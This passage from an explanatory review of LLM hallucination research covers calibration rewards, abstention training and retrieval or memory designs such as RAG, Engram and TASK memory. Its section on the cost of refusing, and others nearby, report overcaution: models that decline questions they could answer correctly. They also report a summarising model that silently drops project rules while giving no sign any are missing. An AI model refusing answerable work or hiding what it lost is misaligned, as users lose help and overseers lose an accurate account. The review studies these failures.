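Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model had to notice missing evidence. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

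| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error while reducing accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar tests, the calibration error was still 0.21, so an application that showed only answers with a stated confidence above 90% could show far more than one wrong answer in ten. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

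In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used rewards from the same family, proper scoring rules, to train the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics. On difficult competition problems, the model's gain in the ratio of right answers to hallucinations was, by their measure, 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which was not used in training, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

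Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to judge their own uncertainty separately from learning facts. The SimpleQA result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still be unable to tell which of its answers are right.

### Abstaining when documents are available

A model with retrieved passages has to judge whether they contain the answer as well as what it remembers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, combine TruthRL's three outcomes with a confidence penalty for this situation. The reward for an answer is:

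1 or −1, for right or wrong, minus 0.5 × (confidence − c)²

Confidence here is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. A wrong answer scores about −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%, so training penalizes confident errors more.

The reward for abstaining depends on how often the model is right when it answers the same question. Software counts the right and wrong answers in the group and, starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely, calculates the probability, z, that the model's true accuracy on that question is below 50%. An abstention earns 0.5 × (2z − 1). With one right answer and five wrong ones, z is about 94% and an abstention earns 0.44. With five right and one wrong, it earns −0.44, so the model loses points for declining a question it can usually answer.

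The researchers gave every method the same five Wikipedia passages per question and tested them all on three question sets. They report accuracy on attempted questions, the share of questions not answered wrongly, and right answers minus wrong ones. The numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Right / wrong | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
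|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.9 / 30.7 | 39.4 / 35.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 53.8 / 46.1 | 55.3 / 44.7 |
| R-Tuning | 30.5 / 16.1 | 36.1 / 22.7 |
| TruthRL | 42.2 / 20.3 | 38.3 / 22.9 |
| CalibraRL | 36.0 / 14.2 | 40.0 / 19.2 |

On Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. On Llama, it gave about six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also about six fewer right ones, so it was more cautious but not clearly better. Its calibration error fell by 31% on average across both models, but remained as high as 0.35 on one question set. It also transferred unevenly to other question sets. After training on trivia questions, the Llama version gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

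### Training the model or filtering its answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate component decide which of its answers to show. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B, without giving it documents. Their score depends on a confidence threshold τ (tau). A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0, so answering raises the expected score only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above τ.

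The researchers trained four versions of the model with reinforcement learning, three times each. For the filter, the original model generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions, and a selector built from the same model learned to predict which were correct. The researchers then adjusted the selector's probabilities to match its accuracy on 500 other questions. A simpler filter used the original model's estimate of the probability that its answer was true, adjusted in the same way.

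The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. The first three columns of figures are for TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and the last is for NQ-Open, an unfamiliar question set.

| | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Average score | Average score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
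| Best version with reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the simple filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. On NQ-Open, every method scored below a system that never answers.

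The selector also responded much more strongly to the stakes. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions it answered fell from about 41% to 21%. For the best model trained with reinforcement learning, the share fell by only two percentage points, about the same as for a version whose reward ignored the requested threshold. One possible reason, according to Terven and colleagues, is that when all the sampled responses to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. This has no effect on training, which depends only on the differences between those rewards.

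This doesn't show that filtering is better in general. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, and its results varied too much between runs to show which version worked best. Terven and colleagues also graded answers by matching their text against a list. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found that this method had marked 40 correct answers wrong. Such grading can make abstention training fail. When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's language-model grader with a rule-based one, the model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right, presumably because so many correct answers had been scored −1.

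### The cost of refusing

The main objection to training a model to abstain is that it reduces errors without adding knowledge, and may make the model refuse questions it could answer. R-Tuning's results on GSM8K are an extreme example. CalibraRL reports that even before any abstention training, Llama 3 8B sometimes declined questions that it answered correctly in most or all of its other attempts.

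The models trained without credit for abstaining provide a rough estimate of how many right answers are lost when a model refuses. They attempted nearly every question, so their extra right answers show how often a guess would have succeeded. By this estimate, a guess would have been right on 12–22% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined and 36–37% of those that CalibraRL's declined. Both rates are below 50%, so on average the refusals were worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who can check answers easily and just wants a good lead would have been better off with the guesses.

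Defenders of abstention reply that developers can adjust the trade-off to the stakes. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that no single threshold suits creative writing, medicine and law, and recommends reporting results across a range of thresholds. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining when they trained Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results on CRAG with documents, along with two scores that subtract different penalties for errors.

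| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right / wrong / abstained | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues call a reward of 0 for saying "I don't know" the best balance, but they judge it by a score that deducts one point per wrong answer, the same penalty used in training. With a three-point penalty, the more cautious model scores higher. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones per 100 questions, which is a sensible exchange only if errors do a lot of harm.

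The reply is therefore sound, but adjusting TruthRL means training a new model for each level of risk. With a stated confidence or a selector, developers can change the threshold after training. This requires the probabilities to remain accurate on the questions users ask, and the results on unfamiliar tests suggest that they often won't.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Training a model to reason before answering can make it less likely to abstain. Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues, on which reasoning training reduced performance at abstaining by 24% on average. Performance fell even in subjects the training had covered. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in other models.

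Ravikumar also describes experiments by Yin and colleagues on "tool hallucination", in which a model tries to use software that isn't available to it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made this more common, even when the training used only GSM8K problems and no tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly, and DPO reduced the problem but made the model less useful.

Ravikumar's explanation is that this training encourages guessing, just as right-or-wrong grading does. The experiments described above support this. Without credit for abstaining, Wei and colleagues' models almost stopped abstaining, and Damani and colleagues' model became less well calibrated on unfamiliar tests. RLCR also trains a model to reason, but it improved calibration, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily have this effect.

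But the reward may not be the whole cause. Yin and colleagues also saw more tool hallucination when they turned on a model's reasoning through the prompt, without further training. Ravikumar reads Kirichenko and colleagues' results as showing that models used the extra reasoning text to invent missing context, which may be one reason for the increase.

Ravikumar also cites a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. It shows that a system that always answers, and answers consistently however a question is worded, must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. A consistent system can avoid this only by being able to say "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for the theorem to apply, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem about how reasoning training affects today's models.

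## Looking facts up instead of recalling them

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" makes fewer errors, but it leaves the question unanswered. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can often supply the answer from a document. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Later designs change the model itself, so that it stores fewer facts in its weights or reads facts from a separate table.

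### The steps of retrieval

A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. A model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors for fast searching.
3. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The software scores each passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, then keeps the passages with the highest scores.
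4. Some systems re-rank these passages with a slower model that reads the question and the passage together.
5. The software places the best few passages in the prompt, next to the question.
6. The model writes an answer. Developers can tell it to cite the passage behind each statement, so that readers can check it.

Retrieving several passages makes it more likely that one of them is useful. FEVER is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. In 71% of cases, the top passage came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages came from such an article.

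Vector search beats keyword search on some tasks but not others. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their vector search with BM25, a standard keyword method, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. But BM25 did slightly better on FEVER, probably because FEVER's claims contain many names, which a keyword search can match exactly. Many systems combine both methods.

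### The formula, with two passages

Most current systems put all the retrieved passages into one prompt. Lewis and colleagues instead paired the question with one passage at a time and added up the results:

P(answer | question) = sum over passages of P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the passage's weight, which comes from the search. It is proportional to e raised to the power of the matching score, so a passage that scores 0.4 higher than another gets about 1.5 times as much weight. The second factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the answer when given that passage.

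Suppose someone asks a system that uses Wikipedia from December 2018 who the president of Peru is. The search returns two passages. One describes the office and names Martín Vizcarra, and the other describes the 2016 election, which Pedro Pablo Kuczynski won. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Weight | P(Vizcarra) | P(Kuczynski) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage about the office | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
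| Passage about the election | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The system answers Vizcarra, which was right at the time, even though one of the two passages pointed to his predecessor.

The formula also shows how the search can improve without anyone labelling the useful passages. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, and in this example the loss is 0.54. If the weight of the first passage rose to 0.8, the probability of "Vizcarra" would rise to 0.74 and the loss would fall to 0.30. Training therefore moves the question's vector towards the vectors of passages that make right answers more likely. Lewis and colleagues left the passage vectors unchanged because recalculating 21 million of them during training would have taken a lot of computation.

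"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested two versions of the formula for longer answers. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer using one passage at a time, then adds up the results. RAG-Token adds up the probabilities across passages at every token, so different parts of the answer can draw on different passages.

Imagine a request for two Hemingway novels, and treat each title as a single token. The first passage has a weight of 0.6 and mentions *A Farewell to Arms*, and the second has a weight of 0.4 and mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. The desired answer gives *The Sun Also Rises* first. Suppose the first passage makes the two titles 10% and 80% likely in their places, and the second makes them 90% and 20% likely:

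RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.12

RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.24

RAG-Token gives the combined answer twice the probability because neither passage has to support both titles. In a real example with these novels, the passages mainly influenced the first word of each title, and the model could then finish the title from its own memory.

The language model in this system, BART, had 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions the system scored 44.5%, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, which had 11 billion parameters and answered without retrieving documents. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written using retrieval and one without it. They judged the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other in 7.1%.

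### When lookup beats recall

A model can reliably recall a fact only if it saw the fact many times in training, but a search can find it in one good passage. Lookup should therefore help most with rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Mallen and colleagues, confirmed this with PopQA, the question set used in several experiments above. The researchers built it from randomly chosen Wikidata entries covering 16 kinds of relationship, because existing question sets were mostly about famous subjects.

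The recall figures for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that this still applies to much stronger models. The shares that Calderon and colleagues measured, when combined, imply that the model stored and directly recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the obscure ones. If a search found the right answer 90% of the time for both groups, searching would add 6 percentage points for popular facts and 30 for obscure ones. Thinking before answering would shrink both gains, and a search for an obscure fact may well succeed less often.

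The gain from giving a model documents can vary considerably between models. In the 2025 tests by Wei and colleagues, before any abstention training, documents gave Qwen2.5-7B about 16 more right answers per 100 questions and 15 fewer wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B gained only about six right answers, and its wrong answers rose by one because it abstained less often. Having documents apparently led Llama to answer more questions without making it much better at recognizing which ones it could answer.

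On SimpleQA, Google's search summaries scored 91% in Oumi's test, and Gemini 3 Pro without search scored 71% in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The 20-point gap is only a rough estimate of what search adds, because the two studies used different graders and the summaries may run on a different version of Gemini 3.

### Deciding when to search

The original RAG system retrieves passages for every question. In many current assistants, search is a tool that the model can choose to use. When it does, it writes a query, software runs the query and adds the results to the context, and the model then answers or writes another query. Questions that combine several facts often need more than one search. To find out how old a film's director was when the film came out, a model may have to search for the film first and then the director.

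The choice of whether to search depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A search adds little when a model assigns 95% confidence to its answers and about 95% of them are right, but if only 60% are right, the model will skip searches it needs. The familiar names that suppressed refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku might also make a model less likely to search, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

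Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, measured how often a small model (1.7 billion parameters) chose to search Wikipedia rather than answer directly. It searched for 34–41% of questions, depending on the test, and scored one to three points higher than when software supplied passages for every question. That fits the idea that unneeded passages can do harm, although the difference is small. The model's rate of unsupported answers was still 15–22%, so it probably searched too rarely.

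### Models that query a database

Giving a model documents does not remove the facts in its weights, which can be wrong or out of date. The weights also cannot hold every fact. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, cites work by Lu and colleagues, who found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size, while repeated passes over the same text add less and less. They concluded that ordinary pretraining could hardly store all public facts, such as those in Wikidata.

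Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to look up specific facts from the start, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Another version of the title calls them "limited memory" models, since the weights are meant to hold fewer facts. From the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", a model should learn that people have birth dates, but get this particular date from a database.

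They prepared the training text in three steps:

1. GPT-4o marked facts in 1,000 documents and added a database query before each one.
2. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on these examples, filtered out queries that were badly formed, too specific or unsupported by the text.
3. A second version learned from the cleaned examples and marked up the whole training set, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

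This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and 15 August 1769. During pretraining, the model saw the query, the returned value and the rest of the text. The loss covered the query and the rest of the text but left out the returned value, so training put little pressure on the model to memorise it.

When the trained model writes a query, software finds the database entry with the most similar wording and inserts its value into the text. If the wording isn't similar enough, the software rejects the match.

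The next table compares these models with ordinary ones trained on the same text. The FActScores are for biographies and include the penalty for very short ones. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing fact in a statement.

| Model | FActScore, ordinary → database | T-REx, ordinary → database |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters | 10.7% → 20.6% | 41.2% → 54.6% |
| Llama 2 design, 176 million | 10.1% → 30.6% | 46.3% → 54.1% |
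| GPT-2 design, 355 million | 14.4% → 23.9% | 44.9% → 58.7% |
| Llama 2 design, 382 million | 14.0% → 31.9% | 52.0% → 58.1% |

The largest model came close to the standard Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0% and 60.5% with about 18 times as many parameters. FActScore measures factual error directly, so this is good evidence that a database can replace a lot of memorising. But the test suits the method unusually well, because both the database and the grader's evidence come from Wikipedia. The result is also poor in absolute terms, since the largest model's average biography contained about 34 claims, about 23 of them unsupported.

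When Zhao and colleagues switched off the database, this model's FActScore fell to 12.8%, so nearly all the gain on biographies came from the lookups. Its T-REx score fell to 38.5%, which is still about three-quarters of the ordinary model's. The weights therefore seem to store many facts that training was supposed to leave out.

The database model had mixed results against RAG. A 355-million-parameter model given four retrieved Wikipedia articles scored 20.1% on biographies, about four points below the database model, but 75.8% on T-REx, 17 points above it. Whole articles contain facts that the database lacks, though a small model may struggle to use those facts in a long text. It is also unclear which base model the comparison used, because the figures for the model without retrieval match OpenAI's published GPT-2 and not the one that Zhao and colleagues trained.

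### Models trained without names

Cohen and colleagues made a simpler change to the training text. Software replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other named things with codes, so that "Taylor Swift wrote a song" might become "PERSON467 wrote a song". A code referred to the same person throughout a document, but not across documents. The model could therefore learn how sentences about people work, but hardly anything about Taylor Swift. Dates and numbers stayed in the text. Software made the same replacements in every test question and passage, then restored the names in the answer.

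They trained models in pairs, one on the original text and one on the text without names, at sizes from 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned both models in each pair on each test's training questions. The first four rows of the table are for the 3-billion-parameter models, and the others are for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens of text.

| | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
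|---|---|---|
| LAMA (fact completion), no passage | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| LAMA, passage supplied | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD (reading questions), no passage | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| Natural Questions, keyword search | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, keyword search | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, keyword search | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The knowledgeless models could recall almost nothing, but they made better use of text. The paper claims relative gains of 20–25% from keyword search on all three question sets. That is about right for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but the gain on FEVER was only 6%. Both larger models failed almost half of the SQuAD questions even when given the passage, so their reading comprehension was far worse than that of current assistants.

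Cohen and colleagues measured how often the models gave unsupported answers, which is closer to a test of faithfulness than of factual accuracy. When the models could choose whether to search, the rate on Natural Questions was 13.2% for the knowledgeless model and 21.5% for the ordinary one. With keyword search, the knowledgeless model also abstained more often, on 19% of these questions compared with 11% for the ordinary model.

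It is hard to explain how the model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions while searching for only 56% of the questions. A model that remembers almost nothing should search nearly every time, yet it scored exactly as it did with passages for every question. If nearly all its right answers came after a search, it was right about 80% of the time when it searched. It would have to be remarkably good at picking out the questions that Wikipedia could answer.

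Suppressing recall may not fully explain the improvement either. Cohen and colleagues also continued training an ordinary model on text without names. Its average score on factual questions with context rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three-quarters of the gain from training without names throughout. Its score without context fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, so it kept most of its knowledge. The extra training could account for part of the improvement with context. If the result holds for larger models, developers could teach a model to rely on evidence without first making it forget nearly everything.

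### Lookup tables inside the network

Another group of designs adds a table that the network consults while it processes text. The original is Engram, from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Ma and Jiang explain the general mechanism in their paper on a variant. The last few tokens, for example "New York City", determine which entry the software fetches. The entry is a vector, which the network adds to its own internal signal at that point:

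new signal = old signal + gate × table entry

The gate is a number or vector that controls how much the entry counts, so the network can ignore an unhelpful entry. No text goes into the prompt, and the model doesn't have to write a query.

The entries in Engram's table are learned during training along with the rest of the network, so they are another form of parametric memory, even though the model looks them up. The test models were trained on 262 billion tokens. Engram-27B was designed for a fair comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, and Engram-40B put 18.5 billion of its 39.5 billion parameters in the table. The tests covered language modelling, knowledge, reasoning, reading, programming and mathematics. Higher scores on these tests show that a model is more capable, but not that it states fewer falsehoods when it doesn't know an answer.

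Engram keeps its table small by letting many phrases share an entry. With a billion phrases and a million entries, about a thousand phrases would share each entry, and that entry's vector would mix unrelated meanings. *TF-Engram* (Ma and Jiang, 2026) instead gives every phrase its own entry. The phrases are collected from web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and a separate model turns each one into a vector. The main model stays unchanged, so it needs no further training.

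Adding 100 million phrases to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, raised its average score on ten standard tests from 57.6 to 59.4. Using a similar number of extra parameters for ordinary fine-tuning gave 58.7. The score on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the closest test to a measure of factual error, rose from 45.0 to 48.2. Scores on two tests of common sense fell slightly.

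Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of whether a model will invent an answer. TF-Engram's entries also represent the meanings of phrases rather than facts about the things they name. An entry for "New York City" may help the model recognise the city, but it doesn't contain the city's population in a form that someone could read or correct.

### Records that an assistant writes itself

The stores described so far are built from existing text. An assistant that works with someone for months also needs to remember what that person has told it. Jia and colleagues describe systems that save preferences, decisions and earlier results between sessions. The simplest method is to keep everything in the prompt and summarise it when it gets too long.

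Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested this with made-up facts about drugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right value in almost every test with up to 7,000 facts in its prompt. That many facts nearly filled its context window, and 8,000 did not fit. The researchers then had the model summarise 2,000 facts in about 1/37 of their original length and asked it 20 questions. It answered eight correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12. None of its answers were made up, but 20 questions are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

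Lost instructions did more harm. Zahn and Chana included 20 unusual project rules in a long conversation, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. After three rounds of summarising, the model followed only 46% of them. It used the usual settings in place of the rest and gave no sign that any rules were missing.

How much is lost depends heavily on the set-up. Sonnet 4.5 got 40% of the facts right after the summary described above, but none in another test where the summary was one-fifth as long as the original. Claude Opus still got 45% right at that length.

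Zahn and Chana instead save each fact as a "Knowledge Object", a record with a subject, a relation, a value and a note of its source. If someone says "we decided against Redis" (a database program), a model saves a record that the team vetoed Redis for caching, along with the date of the meeting. Software turns the subject and relation into a fixed key. When a question comes in, a small model identifies its subject and relation, software fetches the record with that key, and a larger model writes the answer.

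Knowledge Objects gave the right answer every time with up to 10,000 facts, but so did ordinary RAG. Knowledge Objects did better when the facts were nearly identical, for instance when three trials reported different strengths for the same drug against the same protein. Vector search put the right document first only 20% of the time, and adding a check for matching keys raised this to 100%. But when people phrased questions unusually, the system found the right record only 80% of the time. It missed the rest because the small model produced a key that didn't match.

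Different facts can also end up with the same key, a problem these tests don't cover. The three trials share a drug and a protein, so their results would share a key unless the relation named the trial, and one result could overwrite the others. The main test avoided this because each subject and relation had exactly one value. Real sources often give conflicting values, and a model that writes its own records can also save a mistake, which it will later retrieve and repeat.

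### Updating, tracing, delay and cost

The designs differ most in what happens when a fact changes and someone needs to correct it.

| Design | To change a fact | To trace an answer | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Replace the document and its vectors | Read the retrieved passage | A search and a longer prompt |
| Limited-memory model | Edit the database entry | Read the entry | A written query for each fact |
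| Knowledgeless model | Replace the document | Read the passage | A search, plus removing and restoring names |
| Engram | Train the table again | Not possible from the entry | A quick table lookup |
| TF-Engram | Replace phrase vectors, with no direct way to edit a fact | Not possible from the vector | About 4% more time per token |
| Knowledge Objects | Overwrite the record | Read the note on its origin | A small model's reading of the question and a database lookup |

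Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the system's documents would update its answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then switched between copies of Wikipedia from those two dates. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the copy from the other date, it was right 4–12% of the time. Changing the documents therefore changed the answers without any retraining, although about three answers in ten were wrong even with the right copy.

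Deleting facts worked well in the limited-memory design. Zhao and colleagues used invented authors from a test called TOFU and removed some of them from the database. The model then behaved much like one that had never seen those authors, and it kept its other abilities. Real facts could be harder to remove, since the T-REx result suggests that traces of them remain in the weights.

Tracing an answer to its source is most useful when the answer is wrong. With RAG or a database, a person can see whether the source was mistaken or the model misread it. The vectors in Engram and TF-Engram can't be checked this way, so a false statement from either is as hard to investigate as one from ordinary weights. A person can see which entry a limited-memory model used, but still needs the original text to check it, because GPT-4o and Llama models extracted the facts and may have made mistakes.

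The delay is easiest to measure for TF-Engram. Its 100 million phrases take up 216 GB, too much for an ordinary graphics processor, so most of them stay on a disk. Waiting for the disk slowed the model from 481 to 439 tokens per second. Ma and Jiang brought the speed back up to 460 by predicting which phrases would come next and fetching them early. They could build the whole phrase table in about two hours.

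Zahn and Chana report that Knowledge Objects cost $0.002 per question, compared with $0.57 for putting 7,000 facts in the prompt every time. The $0.57 is the full price of a prompt of about 189,000 tokens. Model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which would narrow the gap. The paper gives no price for RAG, which would be a more useful comparison because it also sends the model only a few facts.

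RAG and Knowledge Objects work with existing models, while a limited-memory or knowledgeless model needs special training before it can answer anything. That training took little compute at the sizes tested. Zhao and colleagues trained each of their Llama-style models in at most eight days on a single H100, a processor common in AI training. The largest had 382 million parameters, so it's still unknown whether a much bigger model would learn to look facts up as readily, or would memorise them anyway from the rest of its training text.

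## Where retrieval and memory still fail

Web search has nearly solved short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right, which is close to the highest score possible given the errors in the test's reference answers. Longer answers that need sources still go wrong. The search can return nothing useful, or the model can have the right passage but ignore it, apply it to the wrong person, or cite it for something it doesn't contain. An assistant that keeps notes can also save a false statement and rely on it later.

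### When the search finds nothing useful

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call retrieved passages "sufficient context" if they contain enough information for a definite answer. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns a page that gives only its length and architect. The page is about the right bridge but is insufficient because it doesn't give the opening date.

*Sufficient Context* used a language model to sort test questions by whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the passages were sufficient, but when the passages weren't, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Text on the right topic seems to have made it much more likely to answer, as happened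 with Llama 3.1 8B in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

Models sometimes answer correctly when the passages are insufficient, by combining a partial passage with what they remember. Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose those answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to show. This raised the share of correct answers among those shown by a modest 2–10%. CalibraRL, described earlier, trains the model itself to make this decision.

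The models in that study date from 2024. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its hardest set was chosen to contain questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answer correctly. Low scores on that set are partly due to this selection and don't show how often ordinary searches fail.

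A model may be more likely to hallucinate when it has a little information about something than when it has none. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, using the same wording for invented artworks and research papers as for real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more when it was obscure. The researchers suggest that the training text contains a few traces of an obscure item, enough to encourage a guess. That fits Anthropic's finding that recognising a name can switch off a model's default refusal.

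### When the model ignores or misapplies a note

To study what happens after a successful search, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, put a correct note directly into the prompt. They tested five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B. Each note changed a fact that the model might already have stored. Imagine that a model's weights place a footballer at one club, and a note says he has moved to another. Zhao and Wu measured three errors:

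- **Ignoring the note.** The model still names the old club. Where a model gave the old fact without the note, it also did so with the note in 4.9–46.3% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.
- **Misapplying the note.** Asked about a different footballer, the model names the first one's new club. On a set of facts called CounterFact, this happened on 5.3–24.3% of questions that the model answered correctly without the note. Without a note, the models gave that wrong answer less than 1% of the time.
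- **Using an old note.** If the store keeps both the old and the new version, the model may pick the wrong one. In a test with Qwen3-8B, 53% of the answers about revised facts gave the old value.

A simple remedy for the first error is to push the model towards the text in its prompt, but this can worsen the second. When Zhao and Wu applied one such push to every question, Qwen3-8B's rate of misapplied notes rose from 39.2% to 43.5%. (These two figures cover all the questions about other subjects, including those the model couldn't answer anyway, so they are higher than the range above.)

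Their own method, TASK memory, makes the decision separately for each question. The name stands for text, activation steering and knowledge editing, and each saved memory has a component of each kind:

1. The text note contains the fact.
2. A small, removable change to the model's weights also encodes the fact. To build it, software records the internal activity that the subject's name produces in the network. This pattern serves as the memory's address.
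3. Two steering vectors, v⁺ and v⁻, adjust the network's internal signal while it writes the answer. Training fits v⁺ to make the note's answer more likely. It fits v⁻ to reproduce what the model would have said without the note.

When a question arrives, software runs it partway through the network and measures how closely its activity matches the address. The adjustment is then:

new signal = old signal + v⁺, if the match reaches the threshold

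new signal = old signal + v⁻, if it doesn't

The threshold is halfway between the weakest match on text about the right subject and the strongest match on similar text about other subjects. In the example, a question about the footballer should get v⁺ and a question about another player should get v⁻.

With both the notes and the steering vectors, every model gave the old fact in at most 1.5% of cases on both sets of facts. On CounterFact, the rate of misapplied notes fell to 1.2–7.4%, and Qwen3-8B's rate across all questions about other subjects fell from 39.2% to 7.5%. The vectors don't seem to contain the facts themselves, because without the text note Qwen3-8B gave the new fact only 1.7% of the time, no more often than the unmodified model. Vectors trained for a different memory also produced about 60% of the improvement, so they probably encode mostly a general signal to use or ignore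 a note.

When a fact is revised, software finds the old record and uses the model to check whether the new statement replaces it. If so, the software retires the old record and its vectors. The share of answers giving the old value fell from 54.7% to 10.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.0% to zero for Llama. But Qwen3-8B missed 14% of the real updates, and Llama wrongly retired 34% of the memories when each subject had many facts.

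The updates in these tests are synthetic, and CounterFact's contradict the real world. A model that ignores such a note fails to follow its prompt but gets the facts right. Models may accept a plausible update, such as a footballer's transfer, more readily than an absurd one, so they could ignore notes less often in ordinary use. Zhao and Wu warn that the method would also make a model rely more on a wrong note.

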